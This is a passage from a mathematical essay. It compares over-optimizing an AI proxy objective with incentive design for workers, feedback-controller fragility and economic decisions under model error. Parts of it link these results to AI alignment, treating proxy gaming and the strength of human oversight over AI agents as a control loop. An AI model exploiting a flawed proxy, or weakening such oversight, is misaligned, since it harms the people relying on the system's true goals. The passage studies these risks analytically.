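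Neth objects that this requires designers to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Stopping when things get worse is less demanding, but somebody still has to notice the decline in time.

### Why employers weaken incentives

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Such pay may make teachers work harder but may also lead them to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving students answers to a statewide test in order to improve her own performance rating.

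Suppose that a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. An extra unit of effort on these is worth $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the school. Let $c_{22}$ be the rate at which further effort on thinking becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and $c_{12}$ the rate at which it becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more on basic skills. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best payment per unit of measured skill is

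$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{c_{12}}{c_{22}}$$

The ratio $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is the amount of effort the teacher withdraws from teaching higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills, so the formula subtracts the value of the teaching that the incentive displaces. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the ratio is one half, the school should pay 0.5 instead of 1. If teaching higher-order thinking is instead worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so even a payment of zero is too high. Noise in the test and the teacher's dislike of risk bring the best payment closer to zero.

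If the two tasks don't compete, the ratio is zero and the school should pay the full $B_1$, even though the test omits half the job. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the best payment is higher than $B_1$. An omission justifies weaker incentives only when the measured task draws effort away from the omitted one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case where any incentive is harmful. A building contractor can devote attention to finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, or to courtesy and detail, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless if courtesy and detail get no attention. Since the contractor can move attention freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time leaves none for courtesy and detail, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the client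 prefers.

A second model, from the economist George Baker's work on distorted performance measures, connects incentives to the angle example. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, presents a simple version. A worker chooses two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, at a personal cost of $(a_1^2+a_2^2)/2$. Apart from noise, they contribute $f_1a_1+f_2a_2$ to the employer, while the performance measure records $g_1a_1+g_2a_2$. The wage is a salary plus $b$ times the measure, so the worker chooses $a_1=bg_1$ and $a_2=bg_2$. The joint gain, which is the contribution minus the cost of effort, is

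$$b\,(f_1g_1+f_2g_2)-\frac{b^2}{2}\,(g_1^2+g_2^2)$$

and it is largest at

$$b^*=\frac{f_1g_1+f_2g_2}{g_1^2+g_2^2}=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

where $|f|$ and $|g|$ are the lengths of the arrows $f$ and $g$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The factor $|f|/|g|$ only adjusts for the units of the measure. The factor $\cos\theta$ weakens the incentive when the measure rewards the wrong mix of actions.

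The bonus rate $b$ represents optimizer strength in this model. The joint gain rises until $b=b^*$, then falls, and becomes a net loss beyond $2b^*$. The next table shows the gain as a share of what a perfect measure would achieve. The last column is for an employer who adjusts for units but ignores the angle.

| Angle $\theta$ | Gain with the best incentive | Gain with an incentive that ignores the angle |
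|---|---|---|
| 10° | 97% | 97% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 75° | 7% | −48% |

At 10 degrees, the employer has almost nothing to gain from a weaker incentive. At large angles, a strong incentive causes net harm because the worker puts in costly effort that contributes little. Extra strength never caused net harm in the round region because that model did not include the cost of effort.

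Gibbons also concludes from Baker's analysis that a measure can be highly correlated with an employer's goal and still be a bad basis for pay, because past correlation doesn't show which actions the measure will encourage. For example, a division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together with the business cycle. But only the share price reflects long-term investments, so a manager paid based on earnings may neglect them.

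Some evidence suggests that firms take distortion into account. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of managers at car dealerships, with data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each performance measure was. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the measure that had the least of these problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that franchise owners of fast-food restaurants keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus. They argue that a manager with a strong sales incentive would neglect the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure. A franchise owner has a personal stake in that value.

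For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a weaker incentive is a smaller weight $k$ on the proxy, which keeps the system closer to its reference behaviour. This helps only if that behaviour already includes some attention to what the proxy omits, much as the fixed wage works only for a contractor who would do a decent job anyway.

Employers can also change the conditions that make a strong incentive harmful. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks can't draw effort from the others. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that investors who care about both profit and social impact may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do. Impact is harder to measure than profit, and the manager's bias towards it offsets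 the incentive a profit bonus creates to neglect it. The investors can then offer a stronger bonus without distorting how the manager divides the company's resources.

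## What control engineering learned about optimal but fragile designs

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and acts to shrink the gap between the measurement and a target, as a thermostat does with a heater or a driver does with a steering wheel. Gain is the size of the correction per unit of error, so a controller with higher gain optimizes more strongly. The objective is usually right, because engineers can write down the temperature or heading they want, but the model of the system is slightly wrong. High gain can turn a small mistake in the model into an unlimited loss.

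Delay is a common cause of instability. A text from MIT OpenCourseWare traces the problem to the time a correction takes to affect the measured error. A controller with high gain keeps pushing during that time, overshoots, and then has to push in the opposite direction.

### One step of delay

Let $x(t)$ be the error at step $t$, and suppose that the controller subtracts $k$ times the error it measures:

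$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,x(t)$$

Each step multiplies the error by $1-k$. Any gain between 0 and 2 eventually removes the error, and $k=1$ removes it in a single step, which no controller could beat. Now suppose that the measurement is one step old, a detail that the model leaves out:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\,x(t-1)$$

To see how this loop behaves, try $x(t)=z^t$. Substituting and dividing by $z^{t-1}$ gives

$$z^2-z+k=0,\qquad z=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{1-4k}}{2}$$

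The error dies out only if both solutions have an absolute value below 1. For $k$ between 0 and 1/4, both are real and lie between 0 and 1. Above 1/4, they are complex conjugates whose product is $k$, so each has absolute value $\sqrt k$. The delayed loop is therefore stable only for $0<k<1$, and the design that is optimal for the model, $k=1$, is exactly at the limit of stability.

At $k=1$, an error of 1 cycles through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 forever. At $k=1.1$, the swings grow by about 5% per step, so they are more than a hundred times larger after 100 steps. The error would have stayed at 1 without any control, so the controller does net harm at this gain. A gain of 0.3 removes only 30% of the error per step in the model, but it is safe with or without the delay.

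The table shows the long-run average squared error if a random shock with variance 1 also hits the system at every step.

| Gain $k$ | Without delay, as in the model | With one step of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 7.3 |
| 0.99 | 1.0001 | 67 |
| 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

According to the model, raising the gain from 0.9 to 1 reduces the average squared error by only 1%, but in the delayed system it makes an already poor controller useless.

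This can happen because the error in the objective over gains has no limit here. If it had one, regret would be at most twice that limit. The model's prediction for the next step is off by $k[x(t)-x(t-1)]$, which is small whenever $x$ changes slowly. But feedback returns that error to the system, where it affects every later step, so the gap between the two columns grows from 0.7 at $k=0.3$ to infinity at $k=1$.

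Engineers guard against this with stability margins, which measure how far a system can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before that happens. With one step of delay, it is 3.3 at $k=0.3$ and 1.1 at $k=0.9$. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can have before it becomes unstable, measured in degrees of a cycle. With $D$ steps of delay, the highest stable gain is $2\sin\left(\pi/(4D+2)\right)$, which is 0.35 for four steps and 0.28 for five, so a loop with a gain of 0.3 stays stable with up to four steps of delay.

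### Optimal regulators without guaranteed margins

High gain does not always make a design fragile. A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort, for a linear system whose state it can measure fully. Take a system that grows at rate $a>0$ when left alone, with $\dot x=ax+u$, where $u$ is the control. If squared error has weight $q$ and squared effort has weight 1, the optimal control is $u=-Kx$ with

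$$K=a+\sqrt{a^2+q}$$

The loop is stable as long as the gain exceeds $a$. Since $K$ is always more than $2a$, an actuator still stabilizes the system if it delivers only half the intended force or ten times the intended force. Similar guarantees hold for larger systems. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) relies on them for an aircraft prone to rolling oscillations. At each control input, the gain can fall to half its intended value or rise without limit, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

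A control loop with a large phase margin in degrees may still tolerate only a short delay in seconds. Sixty degrees of an oscillation at 1 radian per second last about a second, but at 100 radians per second they last about a hundredth of a second. Higher gain makes the loop respond to faster oscillations, so it tolerates less delay even if its margin stays at sixty degrees.

The LQR guarantee also holds only if the controller can measure the whole state. Usually it must estimate the state from a few noisy measurements. The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, which combines each measurement with the model's prediction. An LQR that acts on a Kalman filter's estimates is called a linear-quadratic-Gaussian, or LQG, regulator. It minimizes the expected value of its objective when the noise is normally distributed. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle proved by counterexample that LQG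 regulators have no guaranteed margins.

His example has two state variables, one measurement and one actuator. Let $q$ again be the weight on error relative to effort, and let $\sigma$ be the intensity of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by a fraction of more than

$$\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}$$

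This is 5.6% when $q$ and $\sigma$ are both 1, 0.7% when both are 100, and 0.01% when both are 10,000. The filter uses the modelled strength of the actuator to predict the effect of each control action. If the actuator is slightly stronger than modelled, the estimates are wrong, and an aggressive controller reacts strongly to the error. At the time, engineers often raised $q$ or $\sigma$ because they believed this made a design less sensitive.

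*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of Doyle's example for a controller that acts at separate time steps, as a computer does. In that version, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 0.07% too strong or 2% too weak.

How much does a small error cost before the loop breaks? Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, answer this for a similar system. They set the penalty on control effort and the variance of the sensor noise to the same number $r$ and let it shrink. For a small model error $\varepsilon$, the extra cost is proportional to

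$$\varepsilon^2H,\qquad H\approx 2048\,r^{-3/2}$$

The loss is proportional to the square of the error, as it was for wrong weights in a round feasible region. But reducing $r$ by a factor of 100 multiplies the loss from the same error by 1,000, while the optimal cost under a correct model approaches a constant. More accurate sensors and a smaller penalty on control effort therefore make the design more fragile while only slightly improving its performance when the model is correct.

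Lee and colleagues also show that LQR loses its guaranteed margins when control happens at discrete time steps. In their example, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator's strength is more than $1+2\sqrt r$ times its modelled value, which is 2% too strong at $r=0.0001$. They call the main example contrived, but note that systems that respond much more strongly to some inputs than to others are often similarly sensitive.

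Optimal controllers can still tolerate some model error. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG loop remains stable if the model error is below a threshold that depends on the problem. Doyle's result means that no single threshold works for all problems, so engineers have to check the margins of each design.

### Guarantees against any error of a given size

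Engineers also wanted designs whose margins were guaranteed in advance. Their main tool was the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in the 1960s. It applies to two stable systems connected in a loop, each taking the other's output as its input. If the first can amplify a signal by at most $\gamma_1$ and the second by at most $\gamma_2$, the loop is stable whenever $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$, because a signal shrinks each time it goes around. To account for errors in the model, engineers treat the modelled loop as one system and the model's error as the other.

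In the delay example, the error is the difference between an up-to-date signal and one that is a step old. For a signal that turns through an angle $\omega$ per step, the relative size of this error is $2\sin(\omega/2)$. It is near zero for slow signals and reaches 2 for a signal that changes sign at every step. The modelled loop multiplies that fastest signal by $k/(2-k)$. The product of the two factors is largest there, so the theorem guarantees stability if

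$$\frac{2k}{2-k}<1,\qquad\text{that is, if } k<\frac23$$

The true limit is 1, so the theorem rejects some safe gains. It does so because it uses only the size of the error, and other errors are equally large. Suppose that the actuator overreacts to changes instead of lagging:

$$x(t+1)=x(t)-k\left[2x(t)-x(t-1)\right]$$

This differs from the model by the same amount as the delay does, but in the opposite direction, and it becomes unstable at $k=2/3$. The theorem's limit is therefore right for a designer who knows the size of the error but not its form.

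H-infinity control is a design method based on this reasoning. The H-infinity norm of a loop is the largest factor by which it can amplify the energy of a disturbance. An LQG regulator minimizes the average effect of random noise, while an H-infinity controller minimizes the effect of the worst disturbance. By the small-gain theorem, if the loop amplifies signals from the model error's output to its input by at most $\gamma$, it remains stable for every stable model error smaller than $1/\gamma$.

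*State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (1989) made such controllers practical to compute. It gives an exact test, based on two matrix equations, of whether any controller achieves a given $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is too low, the test fails, which means no controller can provide that much protection.

### Why suppressing errors in one place raises them in another

Some limits hold for every controller. The sensitivity $S(\omega)$ of a loop is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$, compared with no feedback. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, discovered that

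$$\int_0^\infty\ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega=\pi\sum_i\mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

The $p_i$ are the growth rates of the motions that would increase without control, and the sum is zero if there are none. *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) derives the formula for stable loops whose response falls off at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies.

Feedback that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the total reduction equals the total amplification for a system that is stable on its own, and for an unstable one the amplification is larger. In a lecture first given in 1989, the engineer Stein (2003) compares a control designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

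One might hope to spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies. Stein replies that this requires the loop to behave precisely as designed at those frequencies, and that no physical system does. Above some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth $\Omega$, bending parts, slow sensors and computer delays make the model unreliable. The increase must then fit below $\Omega$. With a single growth rate $p$ and a sensitivity as low as possible across the band, Bode's formula gives

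$$|S|=e^{\pi p/\Omega}$$

Stein applies this to balancing a stick on one's hand. People can react to frequencies of up to 10 to 15 radians per second, and a shorter stick falls faster. With $\Omega=12$, the sensitivity is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres. At high sensitivity, a minor flaw in the control is enough to drop the stick.

The same limit almost grounded the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its pitch could diverge at a rate of 6 per second, and its available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second. Good control up to 3 radians per second therefore required a peak sensitivity of at least 1.75, and extending it to 20 would have raised the peak to about 2.6. Several teams had used automated design tools and noticed the problem only late in the process. The best phase margin they could have reached was about 35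 degrees, but military rules required 45, so the aircraft needed an exemption to fly.

### Control against a penalized adversary

Risk-sensitive control handles uncertainty by giving extra weight to high costs. For a random cost $C$, it minimizes

$$\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]\approx\mathbb{E}[C]+\frac\theta2\mathrm{Var}(C)$$

The approximation holds for small $\theta$, where the rule simply adds a penalty for variance. Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, state an exact equivalence for linear systems with quadratic costs and normal noise of variance $s^2$. The risk-sensitive controller makes the same choices as a player in a game against an adversary who picks the disturbance $w$ to maximize

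$$C-\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\theta s^2}$$

The penalty discourages the adversary from choosing implausibly large disturbances. Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, attributes this interpretation to Peter Whittle, who described nature as balancing pessimism against plausibility.

A single step shows why the two problems agree. Start with an error of 1, apply a correction $u$, and then let a disturbance $w$ with variance 1 arrive. The cost is $\frac12(1+u+w)^2+\frac12u^2$. For $\theta<1$, the adversary's best choice raises the first term to

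$$\frac{(1+u)^2}{2(1-\theta)}$$

Averaging $e^{\theta C}$ over the normal distribution gives the same expression plus a term that does not depend on $u$, so both problems have the solution $u=-1/(2-\theta)$. A risk-neutral controller corrects half the error, and a risk-sensitive one corrects two thirds of it at $\theta=0.5$ and nearly all of it as $\theta$ approaches 1.

Above $\theta=1$, a large enough disturbance always gains the adversary more than the penalty for using it, so the worst case is infinite whatever the controller does. The average of $e^{\theta C}$ is already infinite at $\theta=1$, because the square of a normal disturbance has an exponential tail, as Laplace error does. Control theorists call this neurotic breakdown. In the general linear-quadratic problem, Roulet and colleagues place it where $1/(\theta s^2)$ falls below the largest curvature of the cost in any direction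 of the disturbance.

The breakdown point limits what a controller can guarantee when its noise model is wrong. For any true distribution of disturbances,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{true}}[C]\;\le\;\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\left[e^{\theta C}\right]+\frac1\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

This is the inequality behind the KL bound on a proxy's error, and *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* applies a version of it to quantum devices. In the one-step example, $\theta=0.5$ guarantees an expected cost of at most a fixed 1.03 plus 2 per nat of divergence. A higher $\theta$ lowers the amount added per nat but raises the fixed term. No controller can lower the amount per nat to 1 or less, because the fixed term would then be infinite.

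Risk-sensitive and H-infinity control are closely related. Glover and Doyle (1988) show in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers* that, among the many controllers that can meet the same H-infinity bound, the one that maximizes a certain entropy measure is the risk-sensitive optimal controller. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, the economists Hansen and Sargent bring ideas like these from robust control into decision theory, where the penalized adversary appears as multiplier preferences.

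Guarding against disturbances made the one-step controller more forceful, while guarding against a hidden delay required a lower gain. The cautious choice therefore depends on the danger. A stronger response can be safer when the danger is an outside shock and the controller's own actions work as expected. Uncertainty about the effect of those actions is usually a reason for restraint, in economic policy as well as in engineering.

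### What carries over to a wrong objective

Control theory mostly keeps the objective fixed and varies the model. Reversing this in the simplest LQR problem, with $\dot x=u$ plus noise, gives a reassuring result. If the designer sets the weight on error to $c$ times its true value, the total cost rises by the factor

$$\frac{1+c}{2\sqrt c}$$

A weight that is 50% too high raises the cost by 2%, one that is four times too high raises it by 25%, and one that is a hundred times too high multiplies it by five. The loop stays stable for any positive $c$. So when the model is right, wrong weights are about as harmless here as they were in the round feasible region.

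The standard theorems, however, assume that the objective is free of the worst omissions. Lee and colleagues, for example, require that every motion that would not die out by itself affects the cost. Without this condition, an optimal controller can ignore a variable that grows by 10% per step, because correcting it takes effort and does not reduce the measured cost. After 100 steps, that variable is almost 14,000 times its original size, but the measured cost has not risen. These guarantees therefore do not cover the omissions that do the most damage in alignment theory.

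Robust control also needs a limit on the size of the error at every frequency. Engineers can often get this limit by testing the hardware, but they can still miss an error of a different kind. A prototype of the Gripen fighter crashed in 1989, and press reports that Stein cites blamed control laws that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. Linear margins don't account for such a speed limit. For a learned proxy, tests on ordinary outputs usually establish only an average error, which is much weaker than a limit on the error at every outcome. The exact limit on $k$ in the delay example was computable because the true equation was known, but Maier and colleagues point out that the true goal of a general-purpose AI system has no such formula.

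One engineering practice applies to proxies even without such an equation. Designers keep the gain low at frequencies where they don't trust the model, even if it predicts that a higher gain would perform better. Similarly, a proxy can be optimized less where nobody has checked its scores. This requires only a judgement about where the proxy is untested, but doesn't guarantee stability. The delay example also shows why a good predicted score can't replace a margin, since the model predicted better performance at each step as the gain rose from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99.

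*Out of Control* (2025) argues that alignment research underuses formal control theory, including robust methods for unmodelled dynamics, mainly on the grounds that these tools may help produce guarantees. Researchers would still need to find a credible class of errors for human values.

*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) goes further and models alignment itself as a feedback loop. Overseers pull the goals of a group of AI agents towards a target, while competition for resources favours agents whose goals pay better. The group's average goal settles at a distance from the target equal to

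$$\frac{\text{diversity of goals}\times\text{pull of the rewards}}{\text{control gain}}$$

Gain now measures the strength of oversight, not of the optimizer. Doubling it halves the distance, so stronger correction is always better in this model. However, the equation assumes that corrections take effect immediately. If they took effect a day late, the loop would be stable only for gains below about 1.57 per day, and higher gains would produce growing swings around the target.

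## What economics learned about acting on a wrong model

A controller with an unmodelled delay becomes unstable once its gain passes a certain level. In many economic decisions, by contrast, acting more strongly makes the result larger, whether good or bad, without changing its sign.

### How strength scales a mistake

Suppose that an investor puts an amount $w$ into a venture that returns $m$ per unit. Larger positions cost more per unit, because of risk or financing, so the payoff is

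$$w\,m-\frac{w^2}{2s}$$

A higher $s$ makes action cheaper, so $s$ is the measure of strength. An investor who believes that the return is $m'$ picks $w=sm'$, when the best choice was $sm$. This gives

$$\text{true payoff}=s\,m'\left(m-\frac{m'}{2}\right),\qquad \text{regret}=\frac{s\,(m-m')^2}{2}$$

Both are proportional to $s$. If $m'$ is positive, the true payoff is negative only when $m$ is less than half of $m'$, however strong the optimizer is. The table shows an investor who believes the return is 1.

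| Strength $s$ | Payoff the investor expects | True payoff if $m=0.9$ | Regret if $m=0.9$ | True payoff if $m=0.4$ | Regret if $m=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.005 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.05 | −1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 0.5 | −10 | 18 |

If the true return is 0.9, the investor falls about 1% short of the attainable payoff at every strength and clearly gains from becoming stronger. If the true return is 0.4, the investor would do better to stay out, and extra strength increases the loss. So strength amplifies regret in both cases, but it amplifies net harm only if the estimate was already bad enough to cause a net loss.

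The general limit of twice the largest error doesn't help here because the error in the objective, $(m'-m)w$, grows with the position, and a stronger investor takes larger positions.

### Acting less when the effect is uncertain

The investor above trusts a single estimate. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered policymakers who know that their estimate is uncertain. Suppose that a central bank wants to raise output by 1, and that an action $w$ raises it by $w$ times a multiplier with mean $b$ and variance $v$. The expected squared miss is

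$$(1-bw)^2+v\,w^2$$

which is smallest at

$$w=\frac{b}{b^2+v}$$

If $b=1$ and $v=0.25$, the best action is 0.8 instead of 1. The bank then falls short by 0.2 on average, but the outcome varies less, and the expected squared miss drops from 0.25 to 0.20.

Only uncertainty about the bank's own influence has this effect. If output also depends on next year's oil price, uncertainty about the price adds the same amount to the expected loss whatever the bank does, so it doesn't change the best action. Barlevy complains in *Policymaking under uncertainty* that people sometimes cite the result as a general rule for coping with uncertainty, although Brainard carefully limited it. Central bankers have found it appealing. In 2019 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, defended a cautious decision by saying that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps".

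Brainard's formula requires the mean and variance of the multiplier. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, works out what a bank should do if it knows only the range, from $l$ to $h$, and wants to make the worst miss as small as possible. If $l$ is positive, the best action makes the shortfall at $l$ equal to the overshoot at $h$:

$$1-lw=hw-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{2}{l+h}$$

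With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, this gives 1, the same as with a known multiplier of 1. With a range of 0.5 to 2.5, it gives 0.67. But if the multiplier could be negative, the bank should do nothing, because any action might make matters worse.

The action this rule recommends can change abruptly. With a range of 0.01 to 1.5, the best action is 1.32. With a range of −0.01 to 1.5, the best action is zero, although the worst squared miss rises only from 0.97 to 1. Barlevy notes that a bank following the rule may therefore do only slightly better in the worst case and much worse in most others.

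### When uncertainty calls for a stronger response

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found that a central bank should sometimes respond more forcefully because it is uncertain about the persistence of inflation, or how much of this year's inflation carries over into the next.

A two-year example shows the reason. Inflation is 1 point above target, and the bank can remove $w$ of it at a cost of $\lambda w^2$ in lost output. The rest carries over, multiplied by a persistence with mean $a$ and variance $v$. If the bank also dislikes squared inflation in both years, its expected loss is

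$$\lambda w^2+(1-w)^2\,(1+a^2+v)$$

and its best response is

$$w=\frac{1+a^2+v}{1+a^2+v+\lambda}$$

With $a=\lambda=1$, the bank should remove 0.67 points if it knows the persistence, 0.69 if $v=0.25$ and 0.75 if $v=1$. The uncertainty multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves in place, so removing more inflation reduces its effect. In Brainard's problem, a smaller action does this because the uncertainty multiplies the action itself.

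If the bank doesn't care about lost output ($\lambda=0$), it should remove all the inflation whether or not it knows how persistent inflation is. Söderström's full model has the same feature. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, traces this to the assumption that persistence is independent of the shocks to inflation when the model measures inflation as a deviation from its target. Without that assumption, uncertainty can raise or lower the bank's normal interest rate, depending on how persistence and the shocks vary together.

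Brainard had already found another exception. Uncertainty can justify a stronger response if the bank's action tends to have the most effect when the gap it must close turns out to be largest.

Economists who looked for the policy with the best worst-case outcome also tended to find that it was aggressive. Onatski and Stock (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, report that most of their robust policies for the US economy, though not all, were more aggressive than the best policy without model uncertainty. Barlevy argues that this result came from the models these economists chose. The example with an unknown sign shows that, in Brainard's setting, guarding against the worst case can require even more restraint than Brainard recommended.

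In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) estimate a model of the euro area and derive an interest-rate path for the European Central Bank that insures against inflation lasting longer than expected.

Caution can also backfire when other people anticipate it. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, consider a bank that follows Brainard's rule in an economy where expected inflation feeds into actual inflation. Suppose that everyone foresees a shock that will lower inflation by 1 point, and that the bank offsets 80% of whatever it faces. People expect inflation to end up 0.2 points too low. That expectation lowers inflation by another 0.2 points, of which the bank again offsets only 80%, and so on. The total shortfall is

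$$0.2+0.04+0.008+\dots=0.25$$

By then the bank faces a combined shock of 1.25 points and offsets 80% of it, or 1 point. A bank with no doubts would have responded just as forcefully, yet inflation is still off target. If nobody foresees the shock, the attenuated response works as Brainard intended. Dupraz and colleagues conclude that society may do best to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does.

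### Portfolios that magnify estimation error

The optimizer's curse also affects investors who use estimated returns to choose a whole portfolio at once. In the standard mean-variance method, an investor estimates each asset's average return, its risk and how it moves with the others, then computes the mix with the best balance of return and risk. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Michaud called mean-variance optimizers "error maximizers" because they favour assets whose returns the investor has overestimated.

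Suppose two similar funds both return 5% a year more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. The best mix is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates 6% for one of them, the optimizer puts 227% of the money into that fund and pays for it by short selling 127% of the money's value in the other. An error of this size is normal, because even with 40 years of data, the standard error of the difference between the two average returns is 1 percentage point.

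Because the funds move so closely together, a bet on one against the other looks almost riskless, and the optimizer makes a huge one. The $s$ from the first example is very high for this bet.

A portfolio's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the savings rate divided by its standard deviation. The investor expects a Sharpe ratio of 0.32 from the lopsided portfolio and gets 0.22, while an equal split would have achieved 0.25. So a portfolio can look absurd and still do only moderate damage when the assets are close substitutes.

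In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio optimization models with the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among all $N$ assets. The models included the basic mean-variance method and extensions designed to reduce estimation error. They tested each model in seven datasets, on returns that had not been used for its estimates. None was consistently better than the 1/N rule in Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio. They conclude that estimation error more than cancelled the gain from optimal diversification.

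A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Return to the payoff $wm-w^2/(2s)$, and let the estimate $m'$ be right on average but have variance $v$. The expected payoff is then

$$\frac{s}{2}\left(m^2-v\right)$$

A portfolio of $N$ assets amounts to $N$ separate bets of this kind. If the investor has $T$ years of data and knows all the risks exactly, adding up the bets gives an expected payoff proportional to

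$$S^2-\frac{N}{T}$$

where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. Equal weighting has a Sharpe ratio $S_e$ and, if the investor puts the right total amount into it, a payoff proportional to $S_e^2$. The optimizer therefore needs more than $N/(S^2-S_e^2)$ years of data to win. For 50 assets with $S=0.4$ and $S_e=0.25$, that is about 510 years.

One remedy is to make every bet smaller by multiplying it by the same factor. The best factor is $S^2/(S^2+N/T)$, which has the same form as Brainard's. The table shows expected payoffs for the 50 assets, as a share of what an investor with perfect knowledge would get. A negative number means the savings account would have been better.

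| Years of data | Full optimization | Every bet reduced by the best factor | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3,025% | 3% | 39% |
| 50 | −525% | 14% | 39% |
| 200 | −56% | 39% | 39% |
| 500 | 38% | 62% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 76% | 39% |

Weaker optimization removes the net harm at once, but with little data it also removes nearly all the benefit. Equal weighting does better because it keeps the investor in the market without estimating which assets are best. A more risk-tolerant investor makes larger bets under all three rules, which multiplies all the payoffs by the same number and leaves these percentages unchanged. Adding assets does change the percentages, because each new asset brings another estimate that could be wrong. A new asset helps only if it improves the best portfolio by enough to outweigh the added error.

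In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins quotes a popular account by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, which says a simulation also found that investors with 50 funds would need about 500 years of data. Collins warns that the academic literature is less clear-cut than this account. Kirby and Ostdiek replied in 2012 that the tests had put mean-variance methods at a disadvantage by making them take extreme positions, and that rules with less trading can beat equal weighting. In 2011 Tu and Zhou proposed combining an optimized portfolio with an equally weighted one, so that estimation error moves the investor less far from a sensible default. Other researchers turned to portfolios that minimize risk and ignore estimated returns, since errors in average returns usually do the most damage.

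These replies support optimization that relies less on the worst estimates, but not the basic method. A rule that wins in a few datasets may owe its success to the choice of datasets, so Li designed a test that compares 13 supposedly superior rules with equal weighting across many datasets.

### Learning that settles on a wrong answer

More data would eventually correct the investor's errors, because the estimates converge to the truth. But if the true model isn't among those a decision-maker considers, they can settle permanently on a bad choice.

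In 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo formalized such resting points as Berk-Nash equilibria, in which an action produces data that lead the agent to choose it again. An action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under beliefs that include only the best-fitting models, meaning those with the smallest KL divergence from the outcomes that this same action produces.

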